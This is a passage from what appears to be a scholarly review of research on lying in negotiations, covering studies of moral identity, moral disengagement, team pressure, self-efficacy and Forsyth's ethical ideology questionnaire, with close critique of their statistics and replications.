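The students then ranked "a moral person" against "polite", "creative", "clever" and "pragmatic", with 5 as the top place. "A moral person" averaged 3.75 among students who expected a random draw and 2.91 among those competing for the prize, while "clever" and "pragmatic" together rose from 2.32 to 2.96. Competing for the prize lowered "a moral person" by about one and a half places among students whose centrality was one standard deviation above the average, and by less than a tenth of a place among those one standard deviation below it.

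Finally, the students estimated how likely they were to tell the candidate the truth if asked about job security. Those who ranked "a moral person" lower were less willing to tell it. Aquino and colleagues calculated that the prize increased the intention to lie by lowering the accessibility of moral identity, but only among students with high centrality, for whom the increase was roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation. The students had expected to negotiate afterward but did not.

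This result has two weak points. First, one description can rise in a ranking only if another falls, so a prize that made students feel cleverer would push "a moral person" down the list even if they were thinking about morality as much as before. Second, Aquino and colleagues' measure of the intention to lie really measures unwillingness to tell the truth, so a student who planned to dodge the question got the same score as one who planned to invent an answer.

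### What the managers said

In Study 3, 112 pairs of students actually negotiated. The students playing managers had filled in the questionnaire at least two days earlier. The candidates had instructions to ask about job stability before discussing pay, so no manager could avoid the subject. The prize was $50 or $150, and again it went either to the manager who agreed the lowest salary or to one drawn at random. Two MBA students who did not know the study's purpose watched the videotapes and sorted the managers' replies, agreeing on 89% of them.

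| Reply to the question about job stability | Example | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Lied | Guaranteed the same job for two years | 22% |
| Concealed | Said the candidate might keep the job for two years | 19% |
| Did not answer | "I can't tell you that" | 36% |
| Told the truth | Said the job would be restructured after six months | 23% |

Before they negotiated, all the managers had correctly answered a question about whether the candidate knew that the job would end, so the false guarantees were deliberate. Aquino and colleagues used a strict standard, counting only guarantees as lies. Telling the candidate that the job might last two years is also deceptive, and 41% of the managers deceived the candidate if those replies are included. The largest group did neither, which shows how much the measure in Study 2 could have missed.

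Managers who lied got better deals. They agreed to a mean salary of $47,776, about 7% less than the $51,147 agreed to by managers who did not lie. A set of transcripts chosen for their low salaries would therefore contain a disproportionate number of liars. However, the managers chose whether to lie, and those who did may also have bargained harder in other ways.

To test the theory, Aquino and colleagues split the managers at the median centrality score and analyzed each half separately. Among the 57 with higher scores, the performance prize raised the odds of lying (the chance of lying divided by the chance of not lying) to about 7.5 times the odds with the random draw (coefficient B = 2.02). Among the 55 with lower scores, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero (B = 0.20).

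Aquino and colleagues had also expected a $150 prize to corrupt people more than a $50 prize, but the size of the prize made no detectable difference. This mildly supports their theory, because if the mere presence of a competition changes which self-view managers have in mind, the amount need not matter much. If scrupulous managers were instead weighing the money against a fixed moral objection to lying, more of them should have lied for the bigger prize. However, this is a weak test of either idea, because one prize was only three times the other and only one manager could win it.

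The behavior of managers with lower scores is harder to explain. The theory predicts that a prize will not change them, because they have less moral restraint to lose. But people with little moral restraint should still respond to money, and a lie was worth more to them when the lowest salary won a prize. Most of them did not lie at all, so they had room to lie more often. Perhaps the instruction to aim for a low salary, which every manager received, was motivation enough.

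### Nine liars

Kennedy and colleagues reanalysed the data from these negotiations, which Aquino and colleagues had given them. Managers with higher moral identity centrality lied less (a correlation of -.31), and liars scored about 0.4 points lower on the five-point scale than those who didn't lie. After the split into two halves, the correlation shrank to -.16.

The split discards a lot of information. The median score was 4.60 out of 5, and the half with "low" moral identity still averaged 3.97, so they mostly agreed that being good was important to them. Hardly anyone in the study openly said that they did not care about being moral. As with the high Machs in many experiments, "low" only means low relative to the other students in the group.

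The smaller correlation also implies that about 9 of the 57 managers with higher scores lied, as did about 16 of the 55 with lower scores. The finding that a prize makes scrupulous people lie therefore depends on how roughly nine liars happened to be split between two conditions. By a standard calculation, the prize could have multiplied these managers' odds of lying by as little as 1.3 or as much as 45.

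Aquino and colleagues also tested directly whether the effect of the prize depended on moral identity, using all four kinds of reply. Chance alone would produce a result at least as strong 4.99% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. For lies alone, the evidence of a gap between the two halves is weaker. By a simple comparison of the two coefficients, chance would produce a gap that large about 10% of the time.

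An earlier account of what are probably the same negotiations adds to the doubt. In *Moral Identity and the Self-Regulation of Unethical Workplace Behavior*, an undated draft, Aquino, Reed and Lim thank the same four assistants for collecting and coding the data. The abstract says that people with high moral identity lied less than others "particularly when there were incentives for lying", which is the reverse of the published finding. But it ends by saying that individual incentives and similar factors weakened the effect of moral identity, so the first statement may be a slip.

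Kennedy and colleagues ran the best check on this result by repeating Study 2 with 194 students at another university. They used the same story, $100 prize and questions about telling the truth, and confirmed that students in the prize group understood that a low salary improved their chances of winning. Students with higher moral identity again intended to lie less, though the correlation was only -.17. But the prize did not significantly change the effect of moral identity. The plausible range for the change was -.42 to .16, where a positive number means the prize affects students with high moral identity more. On the same scale, the original result from 55 students is about .92, well above this range.

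Kennedy and colleagues did not repeat the study exactly. They gave the questionnaire after the students had read about the prize, and asked how important it would be to show the nine traits in this particular negotiation. The answers may therefore reflect the situation as well as the person. They also did not use the ranking, so they could not check whether the prize lowered the accessibility of moral identity. Even so, their sample was more than three times as large, and their results do not support the idea that money weakens the restraint of the most scrupulous negotiators. They were mainly interested in gender. Women had higher moral identity scores than men on average (r = .21 across 33 samples), and in both experiments financial incentives increased lying, or the intention to lie, among women but not among men.

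### Does moral identity cause honesty?

The simpler claim, that people who care more about being moral lie less, has better support. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does Moral Identity Effectively Predict Moral Behavior?*, combined 111 studies from business, education, sport and other fields and found an average correlation of .22 between moral identity and moral behaviour, which accounts for about 5% of the differences in behaviour between people. Correlations were higher in studies where people reported on their own behaviour, but these may be inflated because someone who wants to look good can claim both to value honesty and to practise it.

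Coders judged the lies in the salary negotiations from videotape, so flattering self-reports cannot explain the correlation of -.31. The plausible range for that correlation is wide, from about -.13 to -.47, and the average from the meta-analysis falls well within it.

None of this shows that moral identity causes honesty, although Kennedy and colleagues describe it as an antecedent of negotiators' ethics. In a further study, they asked 324 students about their moral identity, their excuses for hiding a car's faults, and their approval of 16 unethical tactics. Students with higher moral identity made fewer excuses (r = -.26) and approved less of the tactics (r = -.24). But the researchers only measured moral identity and did not try to change it. A strict upbringing could make someone both value morality and disapprove of lying. Honesty could also strengthen moral identity, if people who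 rarely lie come to see honesty as part of who they are.

To settle the matter, an experimenter would have to change how much moral identity matters to people, or at least how much they have it in mind, and then observe whether they lie. A short experiment can't change how much it matters to them, but psychologists try to bring it to mind with a prime, a brief task designed not to draw attention to its purpose.

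Aquino, Reed and Lim tested the effect of moral identity in a postal study of 59 former business students, most of them senior managers, with an average age of 45. Some first completed a task designed to bring their moral identity to mind. All of them then read about a hiring negotiation and reported what they would say in it. Those who had done the task said they were less likely to deceive the candidate. This is direct evidence for a causal effect, but it comes from a small group describing hypothetical behaviour.

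### Reminders of morality

Aquino and colleagues used moral primes in the other two studies of their 2009 paper, neither of which involved lying. In Study 1, 92 students named the five largest American cities, and half of them also listed as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember. All of them then imagined managing a breakfast cereal brand and being asked by a cancer charity for 25 cents from each sale. Agreeing would probably cost the manager a bonus. The prime made students with low centrality see themselves as more moral at that moment, which made them more willing to help the charity. It had almost no effect on students with high centrality, as the theory predicts.

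In Study 4, 33 students played an investment game over 20 rounds. In each round a player could keep 10 points or put them into a shared account, where they were doubled and split among five players, so each contribution returned only 4 points to the contributor. The other players were fictitious and usually appeared to keep their points. Before the game, some of the students wrote a story about themselves using the nine moral traits, while others used words such as "book" and "chair".

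Students with high centrality started out generous, but those who had not written the moral story gave less and less as the others seemed to behave selfishly. Those who had written it kept contributing, and in the last four rounds they contributed about two more times on average than the high scorers who had not. This would suggest that even people with a strong moral identity need reminders to resist a selfish environment, but the result comes from four groups of seven to ten students.

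The effect of the Ten Commandments prime has since failed to replicate in a much larger study. Aquino and colleagues had borrowed the prime from Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely, who paid students for solving puzzles and let some of them report their own scores. Students who first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed 1.45 fewer solved puzzles than students who recalled ten books from high school. In *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with a procedure that Mazar and her co-authors had approved. Their main analysis covered 4,674 students at 19 laboratories. Students who recalled the Ten Commandments claimed 0.11 more puzzles than those who recalled books, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Results varied between laboratories no more than expected by chance, and the prime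 worked no better at laboratories where the students were more religious.

Students in the replication cheated little even without the moral reminder, so it had little cheating to prevent. Among students who recalled books instead, those who could cheat claimed to have solved only 0.15 more puzzles than those who could not, compared with 1.16 more in the original experiment. The failed replication is therefore weak evidence about how a moral reminder affects people who are strongly tempted to cheat.

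The failed replication by Verschuere and colleagues also does not directly refute Study 1. They did not measure moral identity, and the theory predicts an effect only in people with low centrality. Aquino and colleagues also found no overall effect of the prime on willingness to help the charity. But they took the prime from the experiment by Mazar and colleagues, which has now failed to replicate on a large scale, and their result rests on 92 students. Until somebody repeats Study 1 with a larger sample, it adds little to the case that moral reminders keep people honest.

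### Guilt after a lie

The theory's first premise is that people want to act consistently with how they see themselves. If people with high centrality avoid lying because it conflicts with their self-view, they should feel worse than others when they do lie, which researchers can check after a negotiation. Aquino and colleagues left this open, thinking that such people might suffer more or might work harder to talk themselves out of feeling bad.

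Van Zant and colleagues measured guilt in negotiators who had just got away with deception. In their first experiment, 491 pairs of online workers bargained by chat over a used computer with a faulty graphics card, which would cost $1,000 to replace. In half the pairs, the buyer already knew about the fault, so the seller could not deceive them. Of the 246 sellers whose buyer had not noticed it, 181 deceived the buyer by keeping quiet or lying. The deceivers felt guiltier than the sellers with an informed buyer and were less satisfied with the negotiation, even though deception got them better deals.

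A second experiment, with 228 student pairs, tested whether moral character affects how much guilt follows deception. At least a day beforehand, the students completed Aquino and Reed's moral identity questionnaire and two others, on empathy and self-control. None of the three scores had a significant effect. The estimated effect of deceiving on guilt was .74 for sellers with high moral identity and .48 for those with low moral identity, both clearly above zero. The gap is in the direction the theory predicts, and Van Zant and colleagues warn that their sample may have been too small to detect a real difference.

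Selection could also hide a link between moral identity and guilt, if the high scorers who would have felt worst about deceiving told the truth instead. Or the high scorers who did deceive may have found excuses afterwards. Still, the low scorers' guilt is a problem for the simplest form of the theory. Aquino and colleagues wrote that people with low centrality should feel no obligation to live up to a moral self-view, but the low scorers who deceived evidently felt that they had broken some rule. People with low scores seem to think less about being moral but still to have standards they can violate.

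A finding from the first experiment complicates the third premise, that money drives the moral self-view out of mind. Sellers could earn a bonus of up to either $1 or $12.50, depending on the price they got, and those who deceived for the larger bonus felt guiltier than those who deceived for the smaller one. If the larger bonus had kept morality out of their minds, they should have felt less guilty. However, Van Zant and colleagues measured guilt after the bargaining, so the moral self-view could have faded during the negotiation and come back once the deal was done, too late to help the buyer.

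In the second experiment, moral identity also did not predict which sellers deceived. Of the 117 who had the chance to deceive, 90 did. If the true correlation were as strong as the -.31 in the salary negotiations, a sample of this size would fail to show it only about 7% of the time.

Aquino and colleagues could answer that their theory predicts this result, since every seller was competing for tickets in a $500 raffle and the theory says moral identity stops restraining people when money depends on the deal. But the study had no comparison group without such an incentive. The sellers could also deceive by saying nothing about the graphics card, while the managers in the salary negotiations faced a direct question. Moral identity may restrain people more from saying something false than from keeping quiet.

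## Moral disengagement and the excuses that make lying easier

People who care about honesty sometimes deceive a buyer, and many still regard themselves as honest. The psychologist Albert Bandura explained such cases as moral disengagement, reinterpreting one's own harmful act so that it no longer provokes self-reproach. He set out the idea in 1986 as part of a larger theory of how people control their own behaviour, in which they usually hold back from doing wrong because they expect to condemn themselves for it. Someone who disengages keeps her moral standards but does not apply them to what she is about to do, so she can still believe that lying is wrong while no longer seeing her answer to the buyer as the kind of lie that matters.

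Bandura applied the theory of moral disengagement to political and military violence, and later to corporate wrongdoing. Bargaining usually does much less harm, but negotiators have plenty of excuses for lying. They can tell themselves that the other side is a rival, may well be bluffing too, and could have checked the facts.

### Bandura's eight mechanisms

*Why Employees Do Bad Things* (Moore, Detert and colleagues, 2012) describes eight mechanisms of moral disengagement that Bandura identified. Some change how the act looks, some hide who is responsible for it, and the rest make the harm to the victim seem smaller or more deserved. The right-hand column shows what the seller of the unreliable car might tell herself in each case.

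| Mechanism | What it changes | What the seller might tell herself |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The act | "My children need this money, so I owe it to them to get a good price." |
| Euphemistic labelling | The act | "I'm not lying, I'm presenting the car well." |
| Advantageous comparison | The act | "Some dealers wind back the mileage. I'm only leaving out two repairs." |
| Displacement of responsibility | Who is responsible | "My husband told me not to mention it." |
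| Diffusion of responsibility | Who is responsible | "We all wrote the advert together, so it's hardly my lie." |
| Distortion of consequences | The victim | "He'll have it fixed in an afternoon. No harm done." |
| Dehumanization | The victim | "He's a dealer. Those people don't have feelings." |
| Attribution of blame | The victim | "If he can't be bothered to bring a mechanic, he deserves it." |

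In 1957 the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza listed five similar excuses that young offenders used, such as denying that anyone was hurt, and called them techniques of neutralization. Some negotiation researchers still use that name.

Some of these excuses are reasonable. A negotiator who says that everybody expects bluffs about the lowest acceptable price may be right about the custom. A questionnaire that counts agreement with such statements as moral disengagement groups people who talk themselves out of a moral standard with people who never held it. The distinction matters because Bandura's theory concerns people who hold the standard.

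Moral disengagement can be a lasting tendency, as in a salesman who generally believes that careless buyers deserve what they get, or it can be limited to one occasion, as in a woman who believes this only of the rude buyer in front of her. Timing also matters, because if the thought first comes to her on the drive home, it may relieve her guilt but cannot have helped her to lie.

### The lasting propensity

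Moore and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure adults' propensity to morally disengage. They tried out 74 statements on 454 working people and eventually kept eight, one for each mechanism. Respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 7 with statements such as "Taking personal credit for ideas that were not your own is no big deal." None of the eight is about bargaining, because the researchers wanted a measure that would suit adults in any setting. A 24-statement version has two about negotiation, including "It is OK to tell small lies when negotiating because no one gets hurt."

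People who score high on moral disengagement tend to be more Machiavellian (r = .44 among 194 adults) and to attach less importance to being moral (r = -.55). The scores barely correlated with a measure of the wish to look good (r = .05), which is reassuring because people have to admit to bad attitudes to score high.

The researchers then tested whether agreement with the eight statements predicted misconduct. In one study, students filled in the questionnaire and a month later reported how often they had cheated, lied or stolen. Disengagement correlated with these reports at .31, compared with .20 for Machiavellianism and -.21 for moral identity. Adding disengagement to the other traits raised the share of variance explained from 8% to 11%.

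In another study, MBA students imagined being a junior trader whose boss wants them to fax fraudulent information to a client. Of those who answered, 18% wrote that they would send it. Each extra point on the disengagement scale multiplied the odds of sending the fax by 2.15 when the researchers held several other measures constant. One more point would raise an 18% chance to about 32%. In a third study, students played a manager who could save half a bonus by blaming a subordinate for a costly mistake. Only 11% did so, and high scorers were again more likely to (r = .23).

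The strongest results came from 141 employees. Their supervisors and coworkers rated how often they had seen these employees falsify receipts, take company property and commit other offences. The employees' disengagement scores correlated at .47 with the supervisors' ratings and .52 with the coworkers'. These correlations do not depend on employees confessing, although the employees themselves passed the survey on to their raters.

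The correlation between moral disengagement and misconduct averaged .30 across the four studies. Moore and colleagues compare this with an average of .22 for Machiavellianism in an earlier review, and cautiously suggest that disengagement is the strongest individual predictor found so far. But the plausible ranges overlap a good deal, at .19 to .41 for disengagement and .15 to .28 for Machiavellianism. None of the four studies recorded a lie told to someone on the other side of a negotiation, and the closest measure, the fax, recorded only what people said they would do.

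Fida et al. (2022) question such questionnaires. They devised an indirect measure of disengagement that doesn't require people to endorse excuses openly, and analysed it together with an ordinary questionnaire. Only the indirect measure was associated with actual misconduct. The coworkers' ratings suggest that questionnaires do measure something real, but people who excuse themselves most easily may not recognise their own thinking in a list of excuses.

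### Disengaging on one occasion

Even someone with a low propensity to disengage morally may do so when the situation encourages it. Moore and colleagues give the example of a dominant authority figure, to whom people can easily shift responsibility for their own actions. To study disengagement in a particular negotiation, researchers ask participants about that negotiation rather than about life in general.

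Tasa and Bell (2017), in *Effects of Implicit Negotiation Beliefs and Moral Disengagement on Negotiator Attitudes*, studied moral disengagement both as a lasting propensity and on a single occasion. They examined how it relates to the belief that negotiating skill is fixed rather than improved by practice. In their first study, this belief went together with moral disengagement and with approval of marginally ethical tactics. In the second, MBA students who believed that skill is fixed behaved less ethically in a negotiation exercise, and their higher propensity to disengage statistically accounted for the link.

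In the third study, Tasa and Bell changed participants' beliefs about negotiating skill before a simulated negotiation. The results were consistent with a chain in which believing that skill is fixed led to more extreme opening bids, which led participants to morally disengage on that occasion, which in turn led to deception. If the car seller opens at $9,000 for a car she hoped to sell for $6,000, she cannot honestly defend her price, so she has a reason to look for an excuse to lie. On this account, people may come to want to lie before they have an excuse.

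Tasa and Bell's results do not by themselves explain why the belief that skill is fixed should make opening bids more extreme. One plausible reason is that a bad deal is more painful for people who hold this belief, because they may take it as proof of a permanent weakness, while someone who expects to improve can treat it as a lesson.

### Excuses after the lie

In their experiment with MBA students, Aquino and Becker also looked at how people handle the bad feelings that follow a lie. They varied whether the setting had an ethical or unethical climate and whether the negative consequences were low or high. They examined three ways of neutralizing a lie: minimizing it, denigrating the person deceived, and denying it.

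Minimizing resembles Bandura's distortion of consequences, and denigrating the target resembles dehumanization and attribution of blame. Denial is different because the liar claims not to have lied, rather than recasting the lie. Students who felt more distressed denied more, as one would expect if people use denial to get rid of a bad feeling they already have.

Students who lied minimized what they had done less than students who only concealed information. Concealment is easier to minimize, since someone who kept quiet can truthfully say that she never said anything false. But the result fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory, in which minimizing makes people readier to lie, because liars would then be expected to minimize more. It concerns only one kind of excuse, however, and the students chose for themselves whether to lie or conceal information.

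How much students minimized depended on the combination of climate and consequences, and how much they denigrated the other side depended on the combination of climate and how moral they considered themselves. No single kind of person or setting produced all the excuses.

### Negotiating for people who approve of lying

Many negotiators represent other people, such as a company or a union, which can make lying easier to excuse. A representative may tell herself that she lied for their sake, that they wanted her to, or that they share the responsibility. Researchers tested the influence of such a constituency in a series of experiments.

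In the first study, 173 people recruited online imagined that a rival team had come up with the same idea for an advertising campaign, and they had to persuade the rivals to change theirs. Those negotiating for a team were more willing to make false promises, misrepresent information and use similar tactics than those negotiating for themselves (3.54 compared with 3.03 on a seven-point scale). Yet they did not morally disengage significantly more. Negotiating for a team must have affected them in some other way, perhaps through loyalty or a guess that teammates wanted a tough negotiator.

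In the next experiment, 171 students were each told to represent a group, and most received four messages that supposedly came from its members. Some messages were permissive about lying and others were strict. Willingness to use unethical tactics rose steadily from 2.50 when all four were strict to 4.50 when all four were permissive, and the number of permissive messages explained 27% of the variation. Students who received no such guidance averaged 3.67, so the permissive messages seem to have raised willingness and the strict ones to have lowered it.

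Only one experiment in the series recorded behaviour. In it, 109 students bargained for up to six rounds with a pre-programmed opponent, choosing messages from a menu that included some plainly deceptive ones. Students sent an average of 3.87 deceptive messages when their team was permissive, 2.79 when it was neutral and 1.76 when it was strict. The difference between the permissive and strict groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the neutral one.

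The researchers ran two more experiments, with 167 students and 322 online participants, to test whether disengagement was the explanation. They reused the advertising dispute and added a team that urged hard bargaining but didn't mention ethics. The table shows how much higher other participants scored than those with a strict team.

| Team's attitude | Willingness, students | Willingness, online | Disengagement, students | Disengagement, online |
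|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive about lying | +0.96 | +0.82 | +0.86 | +1.04 |
| In favour of hard bargaining | +0.72 | +0.62 | +0.45 | +0.74 |

Participants whose team merely favoured hard bargaining were about as willing to use unethical tactics as those whose team condoned lying. The researchers warn that managers who ask only for toughness may also get dishonesty. But neither experiment included a team that said nothing, and the earlier one showed that a strict team lowers willingness. Part of the gap between strict and competitive teams, possibly a large part, may therefore come from strict teams restraining people rather than competitive teams corrupting them.

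The measure of disengagement also has a weakness here. Participants were asked whether rules should be flexible enough to adapt to different situations. A participant whose teammates have just said that lying is fine might agree because she is reporting their rule, not because she is excusing a lie.

Lying on someone else's behalf does not fully remove the guilt either. In the research on guilt after the sale of a faulty computer, people also felt guilty about lies that someone else had ordered them to tell.

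### Confident and unconfident negotiators

Two research groups studied whether self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can do a particular task well, affects deception in negotiations, and they reached opposite conclusions.

Gaspar and Schweitzer (2019), in *Confident and Cunning*, argue that confident negotiators deceive more because they expect to get away with it. To change people's confidence, they gave participants a negotiation test and then false scores, telling half that they were in the 97th percentile and half that they were in the 47th. In a separate group of 120 people, the higher score raised confidence from 3.18 to 3.60 on a five-point scale.

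People who got the high score thought their lies were more likely to go unnoticed (4.18 versus 3.67 out of 7). In another experiment, those with the high score said they were more likely to use deceptive tactics (3.65 versus 3.24). The researchers then had students sell a faulty iPod by chat, much as in Minson and colleagues' experiment. The buyer, in fact a computer program, asked, "The iPod doesn't have any problems, does it?" Among the 201 students in the analysis, 50% of those with the high score concealed the fault, compared with 35% of those with the average score.

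*Deceitful when insecure* (Sobral, Tavares and colleagues, 2023) reports the reverse. In three experiments using an interactive negotiation simulation, with 460 participants in total, negotiators with low self-efficacy deceived more than those with high self-efficacy. The researchers argue that doubting one's ability threatens one's self-image, which leads people to disengage morally and frees them to deceive.

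Both explanations could be right, since confidence may make a lie look safer while a lack of confidence makes it easier to excuse. Which influence is stronger would then depend on the circumstances, and at least two differences could matter.

The false score in Gaspar and Schweitzer's experiments, the 47th percentile, was almost exactly average, so it left people with little injured pride to protect. Sobral and colleagues' explanation depends on people feeling threatened, so it should apply best when they are told they have clearly failed. If so, deception might be lowest among people with moderate confidence and higher among both the very confident and the badly shaken. Tasa and Bell's work suggests that a poor score should threaten people who think skill is fixed more than people who think they can learn, but none of these experiments tested this.

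The tasks may also have given participants different worries. An iPod seller had to answer one question about a fault that only the seller knew about. Typing a false answer takes no great skill, so sellers mainly had to consider whether the buyer might find out, which is where confidence should matter. In a simulation with more give and take, a hesitant negotiator may doubt that she can get a decent deal honestly and see deception as her best chance. Gaspar and Schweitzer take their own results as evidence against this "instrumental" view, that bargainers deceive when they lack other ways to reach their goals, but Sobral and colleagues' results fit it well.

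Chance could also explain Gaspar and Schweitzer's three experimental results, which are all only just statistically significant. In the iPod sale, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 28 percentage points. The experiment also had no group without feedback, so a high score might have encouraged lying or an average one might have discouraged it. When Minson and colleagues had buyers ask the same question, 39% of sellers failed to admit the fault, a rate between those of the two groups, although the sample was different.

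An experiment could separate the explanations by varying how bad the feedback is and how easily the buyer can uncover a lie. If confident people lie more because they see less risk, their extra lying should disappear when nobody could catch them, but the effect of a badly damaged self-image should remain. Until someone runs such a test, confidence is a poor guide to which negotiators lie.

### Whether the excuse comes before the lie

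Most of the evidence that disengagement leads to deception in negotiations comes from mediation analysis, which tests whether one factor affects another through a third. For the permissive teams, the researchers estimated how much a team's attitude changed disengagement, and how strongly disengagement was associated with willingness to use unethical tactics among people whose teams had the same attitude. The product of these two estimates, called the indirect effect, was roughly 0.3 in both experiments, and the plausible ranges excluded zero.

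Random assignment supports a causal interpretation of only the first of these estimates, because the researchers assigned participants to teams but did not control how much they disengaged. Those who disengaged more may have been more dishonest to begin with. They may also have decided to deceive before looking for a justification, and the calculation would give the same result in either order.

Gaspar and Schweitzer's explanation has the same problem. They tested the whole path from confidence through perceived risk to deception in only one study, with 65 business professionals, and they measured confidence but did not manipulate it. They also asked how risky deception was only after participants had said which tactics they would use. Participants who had just said they would lie might well have understated the risk to keep their answers consistent.

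It is clearer which came first, moral disengagement or the lie, when studies measure a lasting propensity to disengage. The MBA students completed Moore and colleagues' questionnaire before they decided about the fax, so that decision cannot have shaped their scores. The study of cheating, lying and stealing is less conclusive, despite its one-month delay, because participants reported how often they had ever done these things, and some of the lies may have come long before the questionnaire.

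Other research supports the opposite order, in which cheating leads people to disengage morally. Lisa Shu, Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman argue this in *Dishonest deed, clear conscience* (2011), which Moore and colleagues cite. Their evidence needs independent support because the data in other papers by Gino have been questioned. The researchers who studied permissive teams took their measure of disengagement from the 2011 paper, but treated disengagement as a cause of dishonesty rather than a result.

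*Dispositional predictors of moral disengagement and unethical behavior* (2025), a thesis from the Brazilian university Fundação Getulio Vargas, links several individual tendencies to unethical conduct through moral disengagement in three studies with 810 people. This makes the pattern look more dependable, but adding participants doesn't establish whether the excuse came before the act or after it.

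A better approach is to give participants an excuse to deceive. Moura Neto's (2017) dissertation on self-efficacy and ethical behaviour in negotiations, *O efeito da autoeficácia no comportamento ético em negociações*, did this in its second experiment, which manipulated self-efficacy and then moral disengagement. If unconfident people deceive more because they find excuses, giving everyone an excuse should make confident people deceive as much. If the gap stays as wide as before, disengagement does not produce it. Moura Neto is also a co-author of the later Sobral article, which concludes that disengagement does mediate the effect.

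The experiment on teams' attitudes and students' deceptive messages also avoids the problem of order, because the students heard from their team before they bargained. It shows that approval from others can increase lying compared with disapproval, but not that the approval worked as an excuse. The students may simply have done what their team seemed to want.

Excuses and lies may also reinforce each other over time. Paciello, Fida and colleagues (2022), in *Withstanding Moral Disengagement*, describe disengagement as a key link in how misconduct at work becomes routine. A salesman might lie to one customer on impulse and decide afterwards that no harm was done. When the next customer asks an awkward question, he already has an excuse for lying. Researchers who observe one negotiation between strangers would see only one round of this cycle, and could find the excuse before or after the lie,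 depending on when they asked.

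## Idealism, relativism and the gap between ethical views and conduct

Moral disengagement helps people break a standard they hold, but some negotiators may not need it because they never thought bluffing was wrong. In 1980 Donelson Forsyth, an American social psychologist, published a questionnaire on what people think makes an act right or wrong. It grew out of research into why people disagreed sharply about the ethics of psychology experiments. Psychologists call a person's position on its two scales their ethical ideology.

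Ethical ideology is related to how people judge a questionable act and how they feel after committing one, but much less strongly to what they do. In the best-known experiment, the people most opposed to harming others were the most willing to tell a stranger a hurtful lie.

### Two scales and four types

The Ethics Position Questionnaire has 20 statements. Ten measure idealism, the belief that harm to others can and should be avoided, with statements such as "If an action could harm an innocent other, then it should not be done." The other ten measure relativism, the belief that no moral rule holds universally, with statements such as "What is ethical varies from one situation and society to another." Respondents originally rated their agreement from 1 to 9, though many later versions use a scale from 1 to 5. The two scores are almost unrelated, so someone who strongly opposes harming others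 may or may not believe in universal moral rules.

In *Making Moral Judgments*, Forsyth (2020) reports that 30,230 adults averaged 3.8 for idealism and 3.1 for relativism on the five-point version. Most people therefore lean towards idealism, so a "low idealist" in a sample split at the median may still mildly agree that harming people is wrong.

Splitting both scales into high and low gives four types. Forsyth and Pope (1984), in *Ethical Ideology and Judgments of Social Psychological Research*, describe how each type regards deception by researchers. The table shows how the same reasoning applies to a bluff by the woman selling her car, who tells the buyer that somebody else has offered her $5,700 when nobody has.

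| Type | Idealism | Relativism | View of the invented offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutist | High | Low | Wrong, because it is a lie and may cost the buyer money |
| Situationist | High | High | Acceptable only if it leads to the best result for the people involved |
| Subjectivist | Low | High | A matter for the seller's own judgement, on which nobody can lay down a rule |
| Exceptionist | Low | Low | Wrong as a rule, but permissible if she cannot avoid it |

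Forsyth and Pope had 24 students compare and rate 15 psychology experiments, some of them notorious. Absolutists judged the experiments mostly by the burdens and risks to participants, while situationists weighed the risks against the benefits. The study had only five to seven students of each type, so it gives only a rough idea of how the types think.

Two of the questionnaire's ten relativism statements say that whether a lie is permissible depends on the circumstances. A correlation between relativism and lying could therefore be partly circular, much as with the Mach IV. *Individual differences in ethics positions* (O'Boyle and Forsyth, 2021) presents a revised version that keeps five statements for each scale and drops both statements about lying. This reduces the circularity but leaves the questionnaire with no mention of lying.

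The scores are also not very stable. When Forsyth gave people the questionnaire twice, their first and second scores correlated at only .47 on each scale, and later researchers found .57 and .59. Forsyth thinks differences in how he administered it may have lowered his figures. Still, a score taken weeks before a negotiation is an imprecise measure of what the negotiator believes when she bargains.

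### Two temptations to cheat

In *The Effects of Ethical Ideology on Moral Behavior*, Forsyth and Berger (1982) tested whether the types behave differently. They tempted 80 American students to cheat in two laboratory studies.

In one study, each student took a test of "social sensitivity" that supposedly predicted the ability to make and keep friends. The experimenter mocked the previous student for getting only four of twelve answers right, put the answer key back in a basket on the desk and left the student alone for fifteen minutes. The test had no correct answers, so a student whose answers matched the key too often had presumably looked at it. By this measure, 36% cheated, and neither idealism nor relativism predicted who cheated.

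In the other study, each student worked on nearly impossible word puzzles with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The partner pretended to find the answer key, copied several answers and urged the student to do the same. This time 83% of the students cheated, and again the scales did not predict which ones.

These studies could easily have missed a real link. For the first, Forsyth gives six matches out of twelve as an example of a suspicious score, but with only three options per question, a student guessing at random would get six or more matches about 18% of the time. If six was the cut-off, more than a third of the supposed cheats may have been honest but lucky. In the second study, so few students resisted that there was little variation to explain. The sample was also small. Even if all 80 students had taken the same test, a true correlation of .20 would have gone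 undetected more than half the time.

### A lie about a stranger's intelligence

Forsyth and Nye (1990), in *Personal Moral Philosophies and Moral Choice*, used a larger sample and a real lie. They chose 112 students from about 650 psychology students, all scoring above or below the median on each scale, with 56 high in idealism and 56 low. Each student watched what seemed to be a live broadcast of a young man taking an intelligence test. The man did well and said the result mattered to him. The experimenter then asked the student to meet the man, tell him that his IQ was only about 80, and express surprise that he had got into college and doubt that he would graduate.

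The experimenter called what the student was to say either "a lie" or "feedback", and either offered the student $3 or said the shock could improve the young man's grades. Seven students of each type received each of the four versions of the request. If a student refused, the experimenter pressed up to three more times. The young man appeared only on videotape and could not actually be lied to, so Forsyth and Nye counted agreements to lie.

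Of the high idealists, 78.6% agreed, compared with 62.5% of the low idealists. The article's abstract gives 91.66% and 70.83%, but these figures contradict the article's results section and Forsyth's later book. They come from dividing 44 and 34 people by 48 instead of by the 56 in each group. The article is also inconsistent about whether 34 or 35 low idealists agreed. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time if 34 agreed, or about 6% if 35 did.

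Absolutists agreed to tell the lie most often (24 of 28), although they should object to it both because it breaks a rule and because it hurts someone. Situationists came next with 20 of 28, and the published table shows 17 of 28 for each of the other two types. Low relativists, who believe in universal rules, were no more honest than high relativists, with 41 of 56 agreeing to lie compared with 37 of 56.

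### Why idealists might agree to lie

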